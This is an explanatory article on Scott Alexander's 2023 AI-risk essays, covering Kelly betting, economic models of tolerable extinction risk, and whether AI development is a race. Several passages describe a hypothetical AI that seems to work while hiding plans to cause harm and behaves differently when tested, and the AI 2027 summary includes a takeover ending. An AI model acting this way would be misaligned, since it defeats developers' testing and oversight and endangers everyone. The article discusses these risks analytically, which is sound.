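# Scott Alexander's "Kelly Bets on Civilization" and "Most Technologies Aren't Races"

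## What are the two essays, and what were they answering?

*Kelly Bets on Civilization* and *Most Technologies Aren't Races* are two short essays about artificial intelligence by Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. He published them there in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Kelly Bets*, Alexander uses the Kelly criterion, a rule gamblers and investors follow to size their bets, to argue that a technology able to destroy the world should be judged by a different standard from other risky inventions. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he disputes a popular reason for pressing on with AI, that a delay would let China win.

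Both essays concern existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. The fear is that this could come from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work. The hope is to prevent it through alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. An unaligned chatbot is mostly a nuisance, but a superintelligence might have aims that leave no room for people, and they might not get a second chance to correct it. In April 2023, Alexander thought nobody yet knew how to align AIs.

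He does not work in AI policy, and he says so in a disclaimer at the top of the race essay, where he promises to link to rebuttals from people who do. But he had been writing about the subject for years. *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (2017), a post on his previous blog, Slate Star Codex, argues with a writer who had sorted futurists into four hostile camps, one of them planning for advanced AI. Two years after the essays, he helped write AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario of AI progress. He and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo discuss it in the interview *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), on Metacast.

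*Kelly Bets* came out on 7 March 2023. Scene Wiki's *Concepts*, part of an independent index to Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, dates the race essay to 5 April 2023, and a few days later Alexander answered readers' objections to it in the blog's *Open Thread 271*. In the four weeks between the essays, OpenAI released GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on training anything bigger.

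### Aaronson's example

*Kelly Bets* began as a reply to another blogger, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known mainly for his work on quantum computing. He was spending that year at OpenAI on safety research. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a later post about the book of that name, he recalls that around 2008 he and most of his colleagues still thought worries about AI were comically premature.

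Aaronson posted *Should GPT exist?* on 22 February 2023, when people were writing to tell him that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google were risking the future of humanity. Microsoft's new Bing chatbot had just declared its love to a newspaper reporter. Two groups of critics who agreed on almost nothing else, one worried about bias and corporate greed and the other about the end of all life, seemed to him to be converging on a demand to shut the models down. In the post he explained why he would not join them. Some of his reasons were practical. A hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and, as far as he knew, it had killed none of them. If experts described every rude chatbot as a dangerous alignment failure, the public would stop listening before the serious failures came. A ban would also need government force or a very strong system of boycotts and shame. His main reason was curiosity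 about a new kind of thing that could hold a conversation.

Aaronson then gave an example he said he thought about constantly. In the 1970s and 80s, activists fought nuclear power because they believed they were preventing weapons proliferation, meltdowns and poisoned soil. He had never read of one who felt any doubt. By his account, they tied reactors up in bureaucracy and kept driving up their cost, on the principle that a reactor cheap enough to compete could not yet be safe enough. As a result, he said, the world burned more fossil fuel and got the climate crisis. He concluded that the activists were destroying the human future they thought they were saving.

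Aaronson then adds that perhaps global warming will turn out to be the only thing holding off another ice age, and the activists will have saved civilisation after all. He gives this as his reason for not endorsing anybody's detailed AI scenario, whether it ends in utopia or in death by nanobots. He is using nuclear power as a warning about certainty, and it applies to enthusiasts as much as to opponents. Alexander mostly answers a stronger claim that readers could take from the example, that fear of a new technology usually does more harm than the technology does.

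The history is also more complicated than Aaronson's version. One reader of *Kelly Bets*, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, mostly blamed the deregulation of electricity markets, which made reactors hard to finance, and thought that Green opposition only completed the decline. A commenter under Aaronson's own post noted that activists of the time expected oil to run out soon, and so could hardly have foreseen decades of extra fossil fuel burning. Another of Alexander's readers made the point most relevant to AI, that nuclear power has a good safety record partly because governments regulated it heavily and the industry grew slowly. If so, the record doesn't prove that the caution was needless. These are blog comments, not studies, but they make the nuclear example less conclusive than it first looks.

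### What Alexander grants, and his first reply

Alexander accepts the nuclear story without raising these doubts, and adds two parallels. The first is institutional review boards, which must approve research on human subjects. They exist to protect those subjects, but he thinks they have held up studies that would have saved patients. The second is housing, which he takes from the YIMBY ("yes in my backyard") movement, whose members campaign for more building. Cities put new construction through environmental, cultural and equity reviews to prevent harm, and ended up with homelessness and rents the middle classes could barely pay. One reader objected that addiction and mental illness explain most homelessness, but agreed about the rents.

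Alexander objects here to the amount of caution, not to review itself. In an exchange with readers later that spring, which Scene Wiki reprints, he mildly defended something like the review boards. He argued that patients cannot check for themselves whether a study is safe, and that doctors need an agreed standard to point to when a study goes wrong and a jury sees the victim.

Having granted this much, Alexander has to explain why AI should be an exception. His first reply draws on forecasters' distinction between the outside view, which judges a case by how similar cases turned out, and the inside view, which judges it on its own details. In its strong form, Aaronson's example is an outside-view argument that we should be slow to fear AI, because people have feared many technologies and the fear often did the damage. Alexander answers that we may also take the inside view. He imagines Osama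 bin Laden opening a laboratory to make a supervirus and complaining that shutting down progress out of exaggerated fear has killed more people than progress ever did. We could still object because of who he is and what he is making. Technology's good track record in general does not oblige us to accept a particular project whose details are alarming.

Alexander is alarmed by how AI might fail. Other technologies fail "in predictable and limited ways". When an aeroplane has a fault, it crashes, and engineers find the part and fix it. A faulty AI might appear to work well while planning to do as much harm as possible later. It would be cleverer than the people inspecting it, and millions of copies might be in use before anyone noticed the fault. Engineers made most dangerous machines safe by testing them, but testing such an AI would falsely reassure them.

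One reader objected to the bin Laden case, arguing that the inventor's morals are irrelevant because destructive technologies spread whoever invents them, as the atom bomb did. That is true, but the case is only meant to show that details can outweigh a track record. A better objection concerns the word "predictable". Another reader pointed out that carbon dioxide once seemed about as harmless as water vapour, and hardly anyone listened to the few who warned about it. Alexander's contrast does look overdrawn there, but part of it still holds, because carbon dioxide does not behave differently when somebody is measuring it.

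The most awkward objection is that the antinuclear activists were taking the inside view too. They had specific concerns about proliferation, meltdowns and waste, which convinced them that reactors were a special case. One commenter argued that unless Alexander can show the earlier alarmists were wrong for reasons visible at the time, he has only his gut feeling that AI is different, set against other people's gut feelings about other things. Alexander allows that the opponents of every technology may have a story about why theirs is the exception, so he moves on to an argument from betting, which he describes as closer to his "true objection". The Kelly criterion tells a gambler who faces repeated bets to stake the fraction of their money that gives the highest long-run growth rate, and that fraction is never all of it if the bet can lose. Alexander argues that developing a technology that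 could kill everyone means betting everything.

### The claim about China

A reader of *Kelly Bets* on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that gambling is an awkward comparison in one respect. A gambler can always leave the casino, but a country or company that gives up AI still has to deal with somebody else building it. Another commenter said that nobody had the authority, let alone the ability, to enforce a ban.

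"Most Technologies Aren't Races" deals with the national version of this worry. Alexander begins by noting that some people oppose delaying AI because delay might let China, or someone else, "win" the AI "race". He puts both words in quotation marks because he doubts that they mean much here. In a race that would justify hurrying, whoever arrives first gains a lasting advantage, and he thinks that electricity, cars and computers were not races in this sense.

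People who worry about AI had also been using the word "race", for something they wanted to prevent. Readers discussing Alexander's reply to an OpenAI planning statement, also on Astral Codex Ten, picked up the line that an AI race was the one thing everyone was trying to avoid in the early 2010s. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson reports the same complaint from friends, who asked whether OpenAI hadn't endangered the whole world by teaming up with Microsoft and baiting Google into a race. By April 2023, other people were citing the race as a reason to go faster.

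Alexander suspects that these people picked the word up from transhumanists, who hope to use technology to take humanity beyond its present limits, and did not ask what it committed them to. Transhumanists had two reasons for talking about winning. One was alignment. If an unaligned AI could destroy humanity at some level of ability, then companies that care about alignment should reach that level before companies that do not. Alexander accepts the logic and calls it academic for the time being, since no company had an alignment method to win with. (Even with a method in hand, he adds in a footnote, he would rather everyone cooperated in using it.)

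The other reason was the singularity, a period in which AI compresses centuries or more of technical progress into a few years. Alexander thinks this probably happens only if a superintelligent AI can repeatedly improve its own intelligence, using each improvement to make the next. If this loop runs quickly enough, the result is a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days or months. In his illustration, Americans go to bed with China six months ahead and wake to find that it has fusion, nanotechnology and starships, so a six-month lead would be decisive. He was "pretty skeptical" that this could happen with the AI of 2023, because its progress often depended on the supply of compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) that developers use to train and run their models.

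Winning a race to a fast takeoff would also be dreadful. Developers normally find the faults in one version of a system before they build the next. An AI that rewrote itself many times in a night would jump from what Alexander calls level N to level N + 1,000,000, with no chance to debug the versions in between. Everyone he knew who believed in fast takeoffs also expected them to end in disaster.

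Alexander therefore accuses the racers of inconsistency. They say that alignment can be ignored because AI is just another technology, and also that alignment must not slow anyone down because America has to win. He argues that if AI is just another technology, the runner-up can steal or copy it and catch up. A technology powerful enough to confer permanent victory may also kill the victor, so alignment would have to come before speed. This dilemma may be too neat, because it works only if there is little middle ground between an ordinary invention and a singularity, and Alexander himself allows that ordinary AI might tip the balance of a badly timed war.

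### How they fit together

*Kelly Bets* argues that the stake is too large to bet. A reader could agree and still favor going ahead, on the grounds that China will place the bet whether or not America does. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* responds to that argument, the most common one for going ahead anyway, and ends by returning to the same stake. Even if there is a singularity and the AI stays aligned through it, Alexander doubts that the choice between Chinese, American and corporate rule afterwards matters enough to "trade off against the chance we survive at all".

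Alexander could treat AI as a threat to the species in March and as something like a stealth bomber in April without contradicting himself, because the disaster he fears does not depend on a fast takeoff. AIs that only seemed to work could spread through the economy over years, in every country at once, and still end in catastrophe. He thinks one country could win permanently only if AI took off overnight. The essays leave open the worry that a careless rival might destroy everyone while trying to win, and gain nothing. Alexander's only answer was that no one yet knew how to be the careful competitor.

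Alexander also did not want a permanent stop. In *Kelly Bets* he agreed with Aaronson that a world where nobody ever tries to build AI, and everyone dies of something else a century or two later, is "pretty depressing". In his links post for April 2023, which Scene Wiki's *Scott Aaronson* reprints, he said that ideally humanity would spend ten or twenty years going really slowly and pouring resources into alignment, and then go ahead. He had begun to worry about overshooting and killing AI the way people had, to various degrees, killed nuclear power. Aaronson had used nearly the same example.

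Aaronson and Alexander were closer in their views than the exchange suggests. In *Should GPT exist?* Aaronson defined his "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and said it might be as high as 0.02. Some readers mistook this for his estimate of the danger. The day before *Kelly Bets* appeared, Aaronson corrected them and gave an actual estimate: around a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a similar or higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution, but proceeding".

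## Does the Kelly criterion show that AI is too large a bet?

Alexander's betting argument starts with a gambler who brings $1,000 to a casino and can bet on coin flips at even odds, so that a winning $1 stake earns another $1. The gambler has a 75% chance of winning each flip. How much should they stake each time?

Every dollar staked gains 50 cents on average. A gambler who looks only at expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, should therefore stake everything every time. After five flips the average result is $1,000 × 1.5⁵, or $7,594. But the gambler goes broke unless they win all five flips, and the chance of that is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. After twenty flips the average is $3.3 million, all of which comes from a 0.3% chance of holding about a billion dollars. Alexander objects that the value comes from "one super-amazing sliver of probability-space".

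Betting $1 at a time avoids ruin but earns almost nothing. (Alexander gives the average after five such bets as $1,008. It is actually $1,002.50, five gains of 50 cents, though the slip makes no difference to his argument.)

The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly worked out at Bell Labs in 1956, gives a stake between these extremes. Suppose the gambler stakes the same fraction f of their current money on every flip. A win multiplies their money by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If p is the chance of winning, then over a long run about a share p of the flips are wins, and the growth rate per flip, measured in logarithms, is

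g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest where its slope is zero, which happens when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives f = 2p − 1. With p = 0.75, the gambler should stake half their money each time. With typical luck, their money then grows by about 14% a flip, and $1,000 becomes about $13,700 after twenty flips. Larger stakes raise the average result but slow this typical growth. Above a stake of about 84%, typical wealth shrinks, even though each bet still favors the gambler.

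### From the casino to civilisation

Alexander thinks technology in general is a great bet, but he says nobody should stake everything even on a great bet, and "pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%". He imagines humanity trying ten things like nuclear power, each with a 50-50 chance of going well. Some fail and people die in accidents, but the successes make nearly everyone else much better off. If humanity instead tries ten things like AI at the same odds, it survives only if all ten go well, a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024.

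Readers asked where Alexander got the 50-50 figure, which he had assumed. Humanity has a 35% chance of surviving ten ventures if each carries a 10% risk of extinction, and an 82% chance if each carries a 2% risk. In spring 2023, people who worried about AI put the danger anywhere from about 2% to over 90%, so the choice of 50-50 matters a great deal.

The calculation also assumes that there are ten ventures and that they are independent. If they all depended on one unknown fact, such as whether anybody can align a superintelligence, they would succeed or fail together, and humanity's chance would be close to one half. There might also be only one gamble, if an aligned superintelligence protected people from later dangers, or far more than ten, if every new generation of models were a fresh gamble. Even so, risks of extinction accumulate, whereas a society can average out the harms it survives.

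Kelly's formula itself is harder to apply to AI. It gives the size of a bet that the gambler can divide and repeat, but nobody can stake half of humanity's survival on a system that might kill everyone. When everything is staked (f = 1), a loss contributes the logarithm of zero, or minus infinity. So if extinction counts as zero wealth, and utility is logarithmic (each doubling of wealth adds the same amount of wellbeing), no benefit could justify any risk of extinction. Alexander doesn't believe this. He points out that the first vaccination carried a minuscule chance of creating a pathogen that killed everybody, and he clearly doesn't think people should have refrained. He says only that we should treat such risks differently from others.

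Extinction must then have a finite cost. Set its value at zero, and let U(now) be the value of the future if humanity declines the gamble and U(success) its value if the gamble pays off. A gamble with extinction risk x is worth taking when (1 − x) × U(success) is greater than U(now), or in other words when

x < 1 − U(now)/U(success).

The cutoff is 50% if success would make the future twice as valuable, and about 9% if it would make the future a tenth more valuable. The cutoff therefore depends on how much there is to gain, and the casino analogy provides no way to estimate that.

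### Is it a mistake to bet everything?

Alexander had also asked readers to suppose that each extra dollar is worth as much to the gambler as the last. Several replied that such a gambler *should* bet everything. They were right, and Abram Demski (2021) had already explained why in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. When the flips are independent, the average of the final result is the product of the averages at each step, so a stake that maximises average money on one flip also maximises it over a thousand. Demski argues that people who are unwilling to stake everything don't value money linearly. He says their utility is closer to logarithmic, and someone with logarithmic utility would choose the Kelly stake even for a single bet.

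Sarah Constantin disagrees in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*. She points out that Kelly's derivation starts from a long series of bets, each staking a share of what the gambler has left, and assumes nothing about utility. The logarithm appears because each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth by some factor. As the number of bets grows, the probability that the Kelly bettor is ahead of a rival with a different strategy approaches 1. The Kelly bettor also does best at the median and at every other percentile. Staking everything has a higher average only because the average includes outcomes whose probability shrinks towards zero.

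Demski doubts that typical outcomes are a good guide, because someone who cares only about the median result can ignore a 49% chance of disaster. For AI this objection is decisive, because there may be no long run of bets. A person who maximised the median would accept that risk of extinction on a single venture, but only up to about 6.7% on each of ten independent ventures, the level at which the chance of surviving all ten is one half. It is hard to see why either number should determine how much risk to accept. Demski still thinks Kelly is a decent rule of thumb for money, because separate evidence suggests that people value money roughly logarithmically. But that evidence is about personal wealth, and it doesn't follow that the value of a civilisation has the same curve.

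Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had rejected Kelly on principle. FTX collapsed in November 2022, shortly before Alexander wrote, after Bankman-Fried used customers' money for trading. Constantin quotes a 2020 Twitter thread of his that uses the same coin as Alexander, with a 75% chance of winning at even odds. Bankman-Fried correctly says that the Kelly stake for someone with $100,000 is $50,000. He then considers a bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. The Kelly stake is now about $10,000, but he would stake more like $50,000, because he planned to give his money away and thought the world's problems were so expensive that each extra dollar would do about as much good as the last. Constantin replies that donors run out of good projects too, so a second billion buys less than the first.

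Bankman-Fried went further in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the Earths didn't interact. After ten rounds, the average number of Earths is 1.22, but the chance that any Earth is left is about 1 in 840.

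If a second Earth were worth exactly as much as the first, the arithmetic would support his bet. Most people will reject that premise or think he has no right to stake other people's lives. Alexander's case against betting the world rests more on these moral objections than on the Kelly criterion.

### Betting in stages, and refusing to bet

One of Alexander's readers thought the Kelly criterion supports the opposite conclusion. Gamblers who follow it split their money into many small bets and raise their stakes as they win. AI research is already split into many bets, such as ChatGPT and the chess program Stockfish. On this view, developers should carry on, speeding up if the results are good and slowing down if they are bad.

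That is sensible advice as long as failures are visible and survivable. But Alexander fears an AI that hides its faults, so a run of good results would be weak evidence that the next system is safe. Dividing a project into stages also doesn't reduce the risk by itself. Ten stages with a 2% risk of extinction each give a total risk of about 18%. Developers would have to learn enough from each stage to make the next one safer, and at some point they would still have to decide whether to release a system that could kill everyone.

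Another reader argued that refusing to develop a technology is the real 100% bet, because only complete certainty that it will turn out badly could justify never trying it. But refusing means not betting. A gambler who sits out a coin flip keeps their money and can bet on the next one, and a country that puts off AI for ten years can still build it afterwards. Refusing also requires only a risk above the cutoff, not certainty.

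But waiting does have a cost. A third reader compared a one-in-a-million chance of a killer AI with a 10% chance that nuclear war destroys civilisation within a century. With those numbers, it would make little sense to let the fear of AI decide anything. Aaronson likewise thought that, even before AI, the chance of an existential catastrophe this century was far above 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and ecological collapse. These dangers count in favour of building AI only if AI would reduce them, which nobody knows. They do make permanent refusal look worse than a delay, and a delay is all that Alexander wanted. (Whether a rival would use the delay to get ahead is a separate problem.)

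### How much risk is worth taking?

Aaronson confessed to a "Faust parameter" of up to 0.02, meaning he would accept up to a 2% risk in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. This figure described his own tolerance and didn't come from a model. By the cutoff formula, it implies that learning those answers would make the future only about 2% more valuable. One commenter under his post thought he was being inconsistent, because nobody could reasonably put the danger from AI below 30%. Aaronson later estimated the danger at around 2%, right at his limit.

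In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones uses standard economic assumptions to calculate how much risk from AI is acceptable. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when a 1% chance of death cancels out 10% growth. In the United States a year of life is now worth about six times a year's consumption, and the ratio rises as people get richer because extra goods matter less to them.

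With logarithmic utility the ratio rises so slowly that it reaches ten only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and by then the accumulated risk of extinction is about 1 in 3. Jones then raises the risk-aversion coefficient from 1, its value under logarithmic utility, to 2, so extra consumption loses its value faster. In that case society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society shouldn't start at all with either coefficient. Jones admits that he made up both yearly risks.

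Logarithmic utility rules out any risk of extinction in Kelly's formula but allows a risk of 1 in 3 in Jones's model, because the two treat extinction differently. Applying Kelly to civilisation treats extinction as wealth falling to zero, which is infinitely bad on a logarithmic scale. Jones gives death a value of zero and ordinary life a positive value, so the loss is finite.

His second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk when AI is adopted, and uses the same cutoff formula as above. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

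| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With a coefficient of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth adds so little wellbeing that it justifies only a small risk. But if AI halves the death rate, the cutoff rises to between a quarter and a third even for the more cautious societies, because a longer life and a risk of death are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units".

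The results depend heavily on the coefficient, which economists normally estimate from much less dramatic choices. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which builds on this work, warns that the same number determines a society's caution about extinction, its patience and its concern for equality between generations. Jones's model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same danger either way. He acknowledges that many people see a difference, and that this could justify lower cutoffs. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs. growth* complained that the model leaves out the true arguments against extinction and so massively overvalues gambles that risk it.

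*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2026) gives a higher cutoff than any in the table. Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, now compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, since everyone alive will otherwise die. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk x below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

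Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive, so his calculation leaves out the loss of all future generations, which is much of what makes extinction worse than other disasters. An earlier model, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, shows that this can matter a lot. In that model, risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, but selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept larger ones. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration in Bostrom's paper abhorrent. Bostrom has told critics that he doesn't endorse counting only living people as the whole of ethics, and that 97% is the point at which life expectancy stops rising, not a risk he considers acceptable.

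The 97% cutoff also depends heavily on how much people care about the distant future. Bostrom later considers people who discount the future by 3% a year. Applying this discount to his simple launch-or-never choice lowers the cutoff to about 44%, because most of the extra 1,400 years are far away.

The choice is rarely between launching now and never launching. In Bostrom's model, waiting is often best when safety research reduces the danger over time. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months without discounting and two and a half years with it. If the risk starts at 50%, the odds Alexander chose for his ten ventures, the best delay is between nine and eleven years, compared with the ten or twenty Alexander asked for.

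## Is AI the kind of technology that can be won?

Waiting ten years for safety research to improve makes sense only if nobody else can use that time to gain a permanent advantage. Alexander's answer is the one he gave people who favor racing. If AI is an ordinary technology, a country loses little by coming second, and if AI leads to a fast takeoff, hurrying towards it would be close to suicidal. In both cases, it is inconsistent to dismiss alignment and still insist on winning.

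Some people did seem to hold both views. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In the same essay, published two months after Alexander's, he wrote that AI is no more likely to come to life than a toaster. He expects China to use AI to control its population and to export the same systems, which would be bad even if AI were as ordinary as electricity. So he isn't contradicting himself, but his argument depends on a lead in an ordinary technology bringing that kind of power.

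### Electricity, cars and computers

Alexander thinks most technologies can't be won. If anyone won electricity, he writes on Astral Codex Ten, it was Thomas Edison, but Edison's laboratory at Menlo Park did not become the seat of an empire, and every developed country now has electric power. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, but Toyota and Tesla matter just as much today. Computers developed in many small steps between Charles Babbage and Bill Gates, and the centre of chip manufacturing is now Taiwan. Each time "the overall balance of power didn't change", except perhaps while British codebreakers were reading Germany's Enigma messages. He adds that America doesn't base its car policy on the fear that Chinese progress in family cars will make American tanks inferior.

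A reader, Erusian, replied on Astral Codex Ten that "those were all races". Britain won the race in electricity, and Austria and Germany took decades to catch up. America won the race in cars and kept its lead from about 1900 until the 1960s, through two world wars. By the second, the Americans had more trucks than horses, while the reverse was true of the Germans. Erusian wrote that modern Germans may be glad their country lost, but Germans at the time were not.

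Some of this history is wrong. Britain was slow to electrify, and by 1914 American and German companies dominated the electrical industry. In 1903, France still made more cars than the United States. The car is also a poor example of the first country winning, because its inventor, Benz, was German. Other readers thought industrial strength explained both success in cars and the outcome of the wars. Germany had a smaller industrial base and was short of oil, so it would have lacked trucks even if it had kept its early lead in engineering. One of them cited the historian Adam Tooze, who explains the German army's reliance on horses in much the same way.

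Erusian used a better example, Soviet computers, to challenge Alexander's claim that a country which falls behind in an ordinary technology can "steal the tech and catch up". Around 1970 the Soviet Union gave up on many of its own designs and copied IBM's, and it was still years behind when it collapsed. Stolen blueprints don't come with the suppliers, factories and experienced engineers. Another reader similarly objected to Alexander's remark that Gates and Steve Jobs merely left behind big tech hubs. This reader argued that a hub is what a country wins, because other countries find it almost impossible to reproduce and the country that has it can draw on it in a war. Soldiers in Ukraine were already relying on two American consumer products, Starlink's satellite internet and the messaging app Signal.

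The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied the question more systematically in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the subject of an interview in The Wire China. He argues that general-purpose technologies, which are used throughout an economy, do shift power between countries, but over decades. In his view, the gains go to the country that spreads a technology most widely, which may not be the one that invented it. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain by training large numbers of mechanical engineers and using machine tools in one industry after another. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, Ding argues, because American businesses made wider use of computers.

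If Ding is right, Alexander is wrong that the balance of power stayed the same, but the countries that gained were the ones that adopted new technology best, and a few months' head start in the laboratory mattered little. *China's AI Implementation Gap*, also by Ding, uses the same reasoning to argue that commentators worry too much about China's ability to invent. China's weakness is in getting AI into use, judging by its limited adoption of earlier information technology, its regulatory obstacles and its shortage of skilled people. This suggests that a pause in training bigger models would set America back less than many people fear, and far less than a ban on using AI, because businesses could go on learning to use the models they already had.

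By 2026 many other writers were questioning the word "race". Chang Che wrote a New Yorker essay called *There Is No A.I. "Race"*. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, disliked the metaphor because it suggests a finish line, a winner and a loser. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the lead on AI tests changes hands every month or so and brings no durable advantage. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, compare the alarm over Sputnik with the alarm over DeepSeek, a Chinese model that a leading American senator linked to a "Sputnik moment" in 2025. The Soviet Union was first into orbit in 1957 but lost its lead in space within about a decade.

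### Nuclear weapons and stealth bombers

Alexander accepts that countries have raced for particular weapons in wartime, but he distinguishes weapons that a country either has or lacks, such as nuclear weapons, from those that differ by degree. There is no slightly worse nuclear weapon that destroys half a city, but when America built stealth bombers, its rivals had planes that were somewhat less stealthy. He thinks AI is like the bombers, since a company two years behind has an older model, which is much better than no model. AI would resemble nuclear weapons only in a fast takeoff, when a single threshold would separate having everything from having nothing.

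His readers doubted that even the atomic bomb was like this. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 may have killed more people than either atomic bomb, and the Americans had no bombs left after Nagasaki. Their real advantage came later, as they built a stockpile and better ways to deliver it. Alexander also overstates when he says that a brief monopoly was enough to win the Second World War. Germany surrendered before the first nuclear test, and historians still debate whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war did more to make Japan surrender.

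On the whole, these corrections support Alexander's argument. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years and did not keep the Soviet Union out of Eastern Europe. If the atomic bomb arrived gradually and gave its owner no permanent advantage, a slightly better language model is unlikely to give one. However, the monopoly ended partly because America chose not to attack the Soviet programme while it could, and a country with a similar lead in AI might be less restrained.

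If somebody finds a way to align AI, Alexander would like everyone to cooperate in using it. His second choice is a race won by "the good guys." Erusian wanted to pursue the second option immediately, by putting as much money as possible into AI research by people who share Alexander's concerns. A developer far ahead of everyone else has room to slow down for safety, as Erusian thought the Americans had done with nuclear power. The plan depends on whether the developer would do so.

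### Between the bomber and the bomb

Alexander's dilemma leaves out the case in which AI improves step by step and still gives the leader a large advantage. One of his readers observed that everything else looks small to a person who expects a singularity, but a 40% boost to China's economy would look huge to a politician who doesn't. It would not be inconsistent for that politician to want very much to win and to treat alignment as one engineering problem among many, though it might be a mistake.

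The politician would still have to explain how a lead in AI turns into power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, claims that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China carries on, but finds this claim "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginally better model would bring military domination, when a country's strength also depends on its factories, energy, minerals, allies and money. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant, which brings him back to Alexander's dilemma. Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*, reports the economist Jason Furman's more moderate view that being first will probably matter only in some areas, while AI that goes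 rogue will be everyone's problem.

But a small lead could also become a large one without any overnight jump. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months later. If AI begins to help with AI research and both move twice as fast, the rival is still six months behind, but those six months now contain a year's progress at the old pace. At ten times the old pace, they would contain five years' progress. So there is no sharp line between Alexander's two kinds of weapon. The faster AI research goes, the more progress a given lead in time represents, unless the rival can steal the leader's latest model.

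### How fast is AI research speeding up?

In 2023 Alexander doubted that a fast takeoff was possible while compute was the bottleneck. Some of his readers offered supporting arguments. Training GPT-3 had reportedly taken several weeks, so a similar model could hardly rebuild itself overnight. Fusion plants take years to build even with a perfect design, and nanotechnology would need a lot of trial and error in the laboratory. Someone replied that an AI might think of ways to improve a model after training, without retraining it.

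In AI 2027, which Alexander helped write two years later, a shortage of compute slows the takeoff but doesn't prevent it. A fictional American company has an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by March 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the year. In September, 300,000 copies of its newest model are doing research, thinking at about fifty times human speed. They have far too little compute for their experiments but still make a year's worth of progress every week. China, which has stolen an earlier model, is about two months behind, a gap equal to roughly eight years of ordinary progress at that speed.

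The scenario has two endings. In one, the Americans fear China, so they press on with a model they have reason to distrust, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they stop, return to a more transparent design and survive. Alexander mainly turned other people's forecasts into readable prose, so the dates are not necessarily his own. But he did put his name to a takeoff that lasts for months, a possibility his 2023 essay leaves out. In that essay he says nobody could debug an AI that leaps ahead in a single night. If the takeoff lasted months and produced several models along the way, people might be able to debug them, and a careful leader could both win and survive, though it would have to use some of its lead to do so.

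METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain this, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year.

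The estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and AI may speed up messier work less. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can't check it.

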